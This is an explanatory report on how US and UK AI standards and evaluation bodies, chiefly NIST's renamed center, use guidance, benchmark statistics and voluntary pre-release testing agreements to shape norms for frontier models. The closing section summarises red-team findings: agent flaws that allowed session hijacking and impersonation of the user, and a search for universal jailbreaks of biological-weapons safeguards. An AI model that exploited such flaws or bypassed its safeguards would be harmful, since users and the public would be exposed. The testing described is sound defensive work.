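# How National AI Standards and Evaluation Bodies Shape the Norms for Frontier Models

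## The bodies and what they are allowed to do

National AI standards and evaluation bodies are small government organizations that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and recommend how companies should build, test and secure them. Britain and the United States each created one in November 2023, during an international AI Safety Summit, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link them in a network with institutes from Japan, France, Canada, the European Union and several other places.

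Most of these bodies cannot order a developer to do anything. They influence developers through norms, which are shared expectations of how developers should act, whether or not any law requires it. They publish recommendations, or test models and report the results, and developers decide how to respond.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and supports technical standards. The body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. In this report, "the NIST center" refers to the body under all three names. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute ("the UK institute"),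 which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

### One center, three names

The U.S. AI Safety Institute grew out of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. In an August 2024 press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST wrote that the institute was founded "following" the order and described its job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later, he issued an order directing his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The institute did not depend on Biden's order and continued after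 it was rescinded.

In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, without the word "safety", in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The center stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers in slides that month.

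Lutnick did change the emphasis. In 2024 NIST had described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety. Lutnick's list made the center the industry's main point of contact in government and gave it the jobs of evaluating adversary countries' AI systems and guarding American companies against what he called burdensome foreign regulation. He had explained his thinking at an awards ceremony on May 27, 2025, saying that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked and that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

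The 2026 change was about vocabulary and appears to come from Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on September 29. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the instruction covers websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory material from that date on, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications to match, and last edited its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the signing. The agency seems to have issued no separate announcement renaming the center.

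For the purposes of the order, Wiley notes, SI includes everything that Congress defined as AI in 2020: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This definition covers spam filters, so the center's new name doesn't mean that it now studies machines cleverer than any human, which is how AI companies typically use "superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

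The center's tasks hardly changed when it was renamed. The task list on its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follows the June 2025 list, as reproduced by ETCentric and by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy. "SI" replaces "AI". The only other visible edit is that the center is now to work on standards with "NIST staff", where the 2025 list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

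The center's size is hard to determine. NIST's page for the center gives neither a budget nor a headcount. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page with a machine-written summary, puts the initial budget at $10 million, which is weak evidence about 2023 or 2024 and almost none about today. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an advocacy memo, calls current government capacity insufficient for extreme risks from frontier AI and proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities.

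### What the law provides

No statute seems to have created the NIST center. The best evidence is indirect and comes from *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper written for a January 2026 hearing by staff of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which oversees NIST. The paper credits the center's founding to the Biden administration and its restructuring to Lutnick, and it mentions a 2024 bill that "would authorize a similar center". Congress would have little reason to consider such a bill if it had already authorized the center.

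The center does share in NIST's powers, which come from Congress. NIST's general charter, section 272 of title 15 of the US Code, lets the agency develop measurement methods and work with industry on voluntary standards in any field. A narrower provision, section 278h-1, gives NIST a mandate for AI. Congress enacted it through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The Act became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The House committee's staff write that it required NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Both provisions predate the center by years.

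The center's actual work program comes from the executive branch. Lutnick's June 2025 statement set six tasks, in the committee's summary:

- act as the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research;
- run unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems;
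- coordinate evaluation methods with other federal agencies;
- set up voluntary agreements with AI companies;
- work with the rest of NIST on guidelines and on American dominance of international AI standards.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also put the center in the lead on evaluating national security risks from frontier models. The center was to work with other agencies to help build a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluations, gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, support research into how AI systems work and how to keep them under human control, and help write technical standards for high-security data centers. The plan only makes recommendations to agencies, but they do act on it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a slide presentation of NIST's early thinking on how to respond when AI systems fail, opens with the plan's passage on the subject. NIST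 has since published practices on incident response under the center's name.

A new administration could withdraw all of this second layer. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, as Trump did with Biden's, and can drop an action plan without signing anything. A commerce secretary can rewrite the center's task list, rename it again or, as far as the public record shows, close it. Only Congress can repeal sections 272 and 278h-1, so if a secretary closed the center, NIST would still have its general charter and its AI mandate, and its other staff could go on writing guidance. The testing of companies' unreleased models would be easier to end, because it rests on the secretary's instructions and on voluntary agreements with the companies, and nothing in the committee's summary of the 2020 Act requires NIST to do it.

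### Five kinds of authority

These bodies and related government agencies have five kinds of authority between them, and the labels "voluntary" and "mandatory" are too coarse to describe these powers. In the United States, different agencies hold different kinds.

The authority to **publish guidance** is the easiest for an agency to get, because it requires only a subject within the agency's remit and staff who know it. The NIST center uses this authority often. According to NIST's news page, it is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance in carrying out a cyberattack.) NIST will not penalize developers that ignore the final version.

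**Testing by consent** needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements allowing the center to examine major new models before and after their release. Consent matters most before release, because until then only the developer has the model. It matters much less for open-weight models, because once they are released anyone, including an evaluator, can download the numerical parameters that make them work. The center assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

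Another power is **deciding whether a model falls in a category**. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough for special treatment. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the secret benchmark the NSA applies. Trump told NIST and other agencies to develop the voluntary framework around that decision, but the NIST center does not make the decision. An agency with this authority can have an effect without being able to punish anyone, because the label can bring a model to the attention of every other agency.

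**Setting terms for government purchases** does bind companies, but only those that want to sell to the government. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* explains that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issues the guidance, and that contracts must include clauses that could make a vendor pay for violations. The NIST center has an advisory role in purchasing. It has agreed, in a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, to support evaluation of AI models at the point of purchase.

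The last power is the **power to compel**, which means requiring a license, demanding a test or forbidding a release, with a penalty for refusal. The NIST center has no such power, and Trump did not create any in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* (Eastern Mirror) quotes the order's provision that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The Congressional Research Service's report on the order likewise describes an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. An agency would ordinarily need a statute to compel developers in general, as opposed to vendors under a contract.

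The NIST center has full authority only to publish and to test models with their developers' consent, and it advises on purchases. The UK institute has a similar role. The British government set it up within a ministry, without statutory powers over developers, and it too publishes guidance and tests models with their developers' consent. The two bodies have worked together from early on. The 2024 American agreements provided for the center to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements in close collaboration with the UK institute.

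The five kinds are formally separate, but a company deals with one government. A developer that hopes for federal contracts may hesitate to refuse a voluntary test, even if the agency requesting it has no say over the contracts. The heise online article calls companies in this position "voluntold". Outsiders can't easily measure how much of this pressure is real, because a company that gives in to it has good reason to describe its choice as free.

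### Standards, guidance and regulation

Standards and guidance are developed differently and carry different weight, though people casually call anything technical that NIST publishes a "NIST standard."

A formal consensus standard is a document that a standards organization adopts through a set procedure. Federal policy, in the budget office's Circular A-119, lists the features of that procedure: openness to interested parties, a balance of interests among them, due process, a route for appeals, and consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Most standards organizations are private or international. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a 2023 international standard on how an organization should manage its AI systems, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. Developing a standard often takes years, but one benefit for a company is that its competitors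 also had a say in it.

Agency guidance is a document that an agency writes and publishes on its own authority. The agency may ask for comments and take them seriously, but outsiders have no vote, and it can revise or withdraw the text at any time. The NIST center's publications are guidance. Under its task list, the center develops guidelines and best practices, but it *assists industry* to develop voluntary standards. Guidance can become a standard. NIST runs a consortium of companies and other organizations that work with it on AI measurement, and one of the consortium's six task groups is assigned to write a "zero draft" on AI testing, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). A zero draft is an early text that NIST prepares with outside help and then offers to a standards organization, whose members can rewrite it or drop it.

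A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under power delegated by a legislature, and breaking it has legal consequences. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it takes effect. NIST also publishes drafts and invites comments, which causes some confusion. The comment period on the uplift draft resembles the one for a proposed regulation, but the final document will not be legally binding.

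Voluntary standards and guidance can become binding if a legislature writes them into a law or a buyer writes them into a contract. The obligation then comes from the law or the contract, and the original text may stay the same.

### What counts as adoption

News reports often say that a company has "adopted" a recommendation, which can mean any of four levels of adoption. A developer can endorse the recommendation in public (in a blog post, for example), write it into company policy, carry it out, and let an outsider check that it did.

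Suppose the NIST center recommends that developers repeat their safety tests every time they update a model already on the market. The chief executive of Alder, an imaginary AI company, endorses the recommendation by praising it in a post. In the spring, Alder makes it company policy by adding a sentence to its frontier framework, the published policy in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The sentence commits Alder to repeating the tests with each update. In June, Alder's engineers carry out the recommendation by rerunning the tests on an updated model before releasing it. In September, an outside auditor compares the test records with the dates of the updates and finds that Alder repeated the tests for every update.

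The grades can come in a different order. Alder's engineers might have rerun the tests for years without a policy requiring it, or a team under deadline pressure might ignore an existing policy. The evidence for each grade also differs. Anyone can read a blog post or a published policy, but outsiders normally have to rely on Alder to tell them whether its engineers ran the tests in June, so an independent check counts as a separate grade.

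Even if Alder passes at every grade, that doesn't show that the NIST center's recommendation caused the practice. Alder may have started retesting two years earlier after an embarrassing failure, or because a large customer insisted on it, or because its lawyers expected a statute. The influence may well have run the other way, with the center recommending retesting because Alder and its competitors were already doing it. Guidance writers often start from existing practice because it has been shown to be feasible. NIST based one of its recent publications, AI 800-4, on workshops with practitioners and a literature review to identify current practices and challenges. Large AI developers also belong to NIST's consortium, so some of the companies that later agree with a recommendation may have helped shape it.

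Better evidence of cause would be a change in practice that came after the recommendation, or company policy that borrows the recommendation's unusual wording or thresholds. A developer's own account of its reasons helps a little, though it may be partly politeness toward a government agency. Comparing companies can also help. If Alder invented the practice and three competitors adopted it only after the center published it, the recommendation changed nothing at Alder but may have changed a good deal at the other three. Looking at Alder alone would miss this effect on norms.

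## NIST's guidance on managing and measuring model risk

NIST published guidance on AI risk before the NIST center existed. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who in an organization is responsible for what), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure, and manage. It applies to any AI system, from a résumé screener to a chatbot, so little of it is specific to frontier models. Some state laws now reward companies for using it. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the same four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks, including help with making chemical or biological weapons. In a keynote for an American National Standards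 Institute (ANSI) summit, Schlenoff put both documents on a timeline that ends with AI agents, for which no consensus standards yet exist.

The NIST AI 800 series deals with narrower questions. AI 800-1 covers how developers should prevent misuse of powerful models, AI 800-2 how to run benchmark tests, and AI 800-3 the statistics of those tests. Only AI 800-3 seems to have moved past the draft stage.

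### AI 800-1: managing misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft of 800-1, takes its key term from Biden's executive order. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Examples of these tasks in the order include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Most frontier models would probably qualify, but because the definition depends on size and dangerous abilities, a model can still meet it long after newer models have overtaken it.

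The center set seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how they do all of this. Each objective comes with suggested practices, advice on carrying them out, and examples of the records a developer could keep.

A developer might worry that criminals will use its next model to break into hospital networks. Under 800-1, it starts addressing that risk before training. It looks at how people have misused comparable models already on the market, then writes a "threat profile" that identifies the likely attackers, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the resulting harm. It estimates how likely and how serious that harm is, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model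 adds beyond the tools criminals already have. It also plans its safeguards and how to prevent theft of the model's weights.

Once the developer has a model to test, it can start with cheap automated tests, then move on to more expensive and precise ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger. Its testers should get the best performance they can out of the model by rewriting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, since an attacker might do the same. A red team, which plays the attacker, then tries to get around the safeguards. The developer should compare the team's expertise, time and resources with a real attacker's and make up for any gap, for instance by giving the team extra access to the model.

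Some of the draft's firmest advice concerns theft. If a model is safe only while outsiders can't access it, the center advised developing it only when the risk of unauthorized access is sufficiently low, and adjusting or halting development if that risk rises.

The center acknowledged how little anyone could measure. Benchmarks that cost little to run may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests don't confirm. Developers often can't imitate a real attacker, because they lack the attacker's resources or because doing so would be dangerous or unethical. There are few ways to judge whether a safeguard would work in real-world conditions.

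### How comments changed the draft

NIST released the first draft of 800-1 on July 26, 2024, and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the center to admit that nobody yet knew how to measure some of these risks, and to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. It also complained that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

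The changes listed in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* largely match these complaints. The center added an appendix on measuring misuse risk and two more that apply the guidelines to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. It wrote new material for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers, and adjusted the text for developers of open models. It also put more weight on marginal risk, which matters a good deal to those developers because releasing a model adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help from a search engine or another downloadable model.

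The center published this second draft on January 15, 2025. Five days later, Trump rescinded the executive order that the draft relied on for its central definition and part of its stated purpose. The comment period stayed open until March 15, but NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

NIST's numbering also gives some reason to think the center set the misuse guide, 800-1, aside and kept one part of its subject. By November 2026 the agency was issuing AI drafts in a new series, Special Publication 2400. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) revised a guide to attacks on AI systems, formerly NIST AI 100-2, which became SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, 800-1 would have become SP 2400-801, but NIST gave that number to the draft on uplift it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This is thin evidence, though, because the pattern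 comes from a single renumbered document.

### AI 800-2: running a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that many models attempt. In an automated benchmark, software grades the answers. The center released the initial draft of 800-2 on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, deploy or test AI systems, and it draws on the center's experience evaluating frontier models with leading American companies. The draft has three groups of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

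The draft has had one documented use so far. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that now has ten members, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper is written for independent evaluators, builds on 800-2, and fills in much of the practical detail.

**Define.** In Practices 1.1 and 1.2 of the draft, the center asks evaluators to set clear objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. The network specifies that evaluators should write down why they are testing, exactly which ability they want to measure, and what they are leaving out. Then they should check that the benchmark measures that ability. NIST has pointed out that people often claim to have measured "mathematical reasoning" when they have only measured accuracy at answering math problems. Evaluators should also avoid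 benchmarks so easy that all the leading models get similar high scores, and benchmarks whose questions may have been in a model's training data.

Evaluators next write a protocol for running the test, which sets the questions, prompt format, model settings and scoring method. The network took three principles for it from 800-2: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. These can conflict. The same prompt may suit one model and make another look worse than it is, so giving it to every model can be less fair than it looks. The network says evaluators should always score answers the same way, but may vary the prompts when they want to know the best each model can do. They should log every change and its effect. If a language model does the grading, they should compare its grades with human grades on a sample of answers.

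**Report.** Evaluators then have to analyze the scores and describe what they mean. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) refers to Practice 3.3, on qualifying the claims in a report. For example, a high score on 200 chemistry questions supports a claim about how a model performs on similar questions, but is much weaker evidence of whether it could help someone in a laboratory.

The center took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and asked in particular which of the draft's practices were established and which were still emerging. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a civil society coalition commended the center for trying to make evaluations more valid and easier to reproduce. EPIC (2026), a privacy group and one of the 18 organizations behind the letter, summarized its two main requests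 as explicit civil rights requirements and benchmarks for specific fields such as housing and lending.

Outsiders can't tell how typical these requests were. The center said it did not plan to publish the comments, so the public sees mainly those that commenters chose to post. This will also make it hard to trace whose suggestions end up in the final text. There seems to be no final text yet, and the network's July guidance links to the initial draft.

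### A comparison of two models

Suppose that model A answers 132 of 200 benchmark questions correctly and model B answers 120. A leaderboard would show A ahead, by 66% to 60%. But the 200 questions are only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another 200 would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error is a measure of how much a score would typically vary for this reason. For a proportion *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

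- model A: √(0.66 × 0.34 / 200) = 0.0335, or about 3.3 percentage points
- model B: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.0346, or about 3.5 percentage points

If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0335² + 0.0346²) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 6 ± 9.4 points, or roughly −3 to +15. This range includes zero, so the results are consistent with A being far better than B or slightly worse. A ranking alone hides this uncertainty. If the gap stayed at six points, the evaluator would need about 500 questions for each model before the interval excluded zero.

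In practice both models usually answer the same 200 questions, so their scores are not independent. A question that is hard for A is often hard for B as well. A paired analysis takes account of this by comparing the models question by question. Suppose the results looked like this:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 114 | 18 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 62 |

The totals are still 132 and 120, but the models agree on 176 questions. The gap comes entirely from the other 24, of which A answers 18 correctly and B answers 6. The standard error of the difference is now √(24 − 12²/200) / 200 = 0.024, half what it was. The 95% interval runs from about +1 to +11 points, so on this evidence A is probably better.

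Pairing doesn't always help this much. If A's successes were independent of B's, the models would disagree on about 94 questions, and the interval would be as wide as in the independent calculation. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two totals alone, so an evaluator has to publish the results for each question, or at least the paired calculation.

### AI 800-3: which accuracy?

These intervals apply to questions *like* the 200 in the benchmark, but someone might only want to know how the models do on those exact 200. NIST separates the two in AI 800-3, a finished report that the center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory released on February 19, 2026. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often report a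 single figure without specifying which they mean.

The choice changes the uncertainty. A model's results vary for two reasons: some questions are harder for it than others, and it may answer the same question differently on different tries. If an evaluator asks *n* questions and runs each one *k* times, then in the simplest case

variance of generalized accuracy = (variance between questions)/*n* + (variance within questions)/(*nk*)

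The first term disappears for benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. Extra runs shrink only the second term, so an evaluator who wants a more precise estimate of accuracy on similar questions will eventually need more questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. NIST found that the simple formula above for each model's score gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

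NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. NIST applied it to 22 frontier models on three well-known benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were close to those from simple averaging but had narrower intervals. However, the method requires more assumptions about the data, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

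The method also revealed patterns that an average score hides. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. On each of two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on any given question when answering word problems about simple tables, but they were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on another when judging whether arguments were logically valid. A hospital or a bank choosing a model would probably want to know about that difference.

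### A platform with hidden questions

Better statistics don't help much if a model was trained on the test questions. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. A model trained on these may score higher than it would on new questions of the same difficulty.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform, which NIST (2026) announced on July 27, is meant to avoid this by keeping the test data hidden. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the platform, rather than the center. Organizations with original data can contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform on the task. Developers can submit models and see how they compare with others. Participation is voluntary, and NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive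 material that is not secret.

In its road map for the platform, NIST (2026) gave another reason for withholding the data: some owners don't want theirs made public. A laboratory could have models tested on its unpublished results without disclosing those results.

The platform opened with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. None of the first three tasks measures the dangerous abilities that 800-1 is about. NIST will publish scores with measures of uncertainty, but its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

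Hidden data also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check it for bad questions. Taylor (2026), who set up the NIST center and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". An evaluator can partly meet this demand by publishing the task, the scoring rules and a few sample questions, but readers still have to trust the evaluator about the questions they can't see.

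### What would count as adoption

The international network's use of 800-2 shows that other governments found the draft worth building on, but this endorsement is not entirely independent because the United States belongs to the network. Evidence about developers would have to come instead from their frontier frameworks and from system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models.

A citation in one of these documents would be only a public endorsement. NIST's influence would be fairly clear if a developer that used to publish only percentages began to report paired comparisons after February 2026 and used NIST's terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Ordinary confidence intervals would be weaker evidence, because statisticians have recommended them for decades.

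### Is the guidance too vague?

A developer could agree with nearly all of 800-1 without changing its practices. The center invited organizations to meet its objectives in ways they considered appropriate and proportionate, and to weigh risks against their own "organizational risk tolerances". It asked for adequate safeguards, but its practices for planning and measurement included no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Two developers could run the same tests on equally dangerous models and make opposite decisions about release, and both could fairly claim to have followed the guidance. The problem extends beyond 800-1. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST report that found AI standards often lack clear metrics and proposed a way to judge whether they achieve anything.

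The usual defense is that thresholds are no use until people agree on how to measure. Suppose a regulator banned the release of any model that scored 65% or more on a 200-question test of dangerous knowledge. If a model scored 66%, the 95% interval would run from about 59% to 73%, so its true score could be above or below the threshold. A different prompt might also change the score. Unless the regulator also fixed the prompts, the scoring and the number of questions, a developer would have some freedom to choose its result.

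This is a good defense of 800-2 and 800-3, which are about measurement. It works less well for 800-1. Better tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, but they can't determine how much of that risk the public should have to accept, and 800-1 leaves that decision to the company that wants to sell the model. NIST has also more recently proposed an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that offers organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. Meanwhile, the NSA already applies a secret capability threshold under Executive Order 14409, even though there is no agreement on methods and 800-2 is, as far as the public record shows, still a draft.

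## Agreements to test models before release

To test a model before its release, the NIST center has to ask the developer for access. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree to provide it, in August 2024. By December, the center and the UK institute had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed while Joe Biden was president, but nobody announced it. The agreement became public in March 2025, when Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, mentioned it on a podcast. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) could not establish whether xAI had actually given the center a model to test.

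On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST has not explained what changed, but its press releases differ in emphasis. The 2024 release discussed evaluating "capabilities and safety risks", with the UK institute as a close partner, while the 2026 release discussed national security and international AI competition and did not mention the UK institute.

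The 2026 announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days, though NIST had already emailed the text to subscribers. Gold's *It feels like early COVID* reported for CNN in August that the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The agreements seem to have survived. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the center was still testing frontier models as before.

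*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report from June that the administration was pressing Meta by email to sign an agreement, and that Meta was the only major American developer still holding out. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) covers the same push, and the quotation in its headline suggests that a deal was close. Neither Meta nor Amazon, which the Times apparently did not count as a major developer, seems to have announced an agreement by early December, though either could have signed quietly, as xAI did.

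### What the agreements provide

The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record how two parties intend to work together. Such memoranda usually create no legally enforceable duties, and either side can normally withdraw. The renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic take the same form, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In its release, NIST calls the three newer ones simply "agreements".

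Federal laboratories also have a more formal option, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress authorized in 1986. NIST has used CRADAs for members of its AI consortium. Under a CRADA, a laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, to joint work with a company. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions. Federal law already exempts a company's trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and a CRADA can extend similar protection for up to five years to commercially sensitive information that government researchers produce.

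NIST does not appear to have published the text of any of the testing agreements, so outsiders know the terms only from press releases and the companies' accounts. The administration also declined to produce key documents about the separate testing framework under Executive Order 14409, even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

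The center's testers often get versions of models that customers don't. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it measures its refusals as much as its skill. Testing a version without safeguards better shows what an attacker could do after getting around them. The tests concentrate on national security, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) names cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons among the subjects. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

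By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under these arrangements, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, a fast pace for a staff that Gold puts at roughly 30. But the total seems to include assessments made after release, and NIST has not listed the models. It also hasn't explained how much work counts as one evaluation, so a quick check and a two-month study might each count once.

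Developers and officials elsewhere in government receive the findings, but the public now sees less than it did. In June 2026, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

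The announced terms don't require developers to wait for test results before releasing a model or to fix the problems testers find. NIST's announcement describes the goal as "voluntary product improvements", and the 30 days of early access that Trump requested in Executive Order 14409 are also voluntary.

Other parts of the government can stop a release, though. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. The center appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the test results had little influence on the decision.

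### What testers found in 2025

The most detailed public example comes from 2025, when the NIST center and the UK institute tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 12, both companies published accounts of the work.

The center worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but further analysis showed otherwise. Their demonstration succeeded about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the problem within one business day of learning of it.

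Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the center's staff understand how the system worked, but they red-teamed the version that OpenAI had already released, so this was not really a success for testing before release. If the staff had finished earlier, OpenAI could have fixed the flaws before anyone used the product.

The UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

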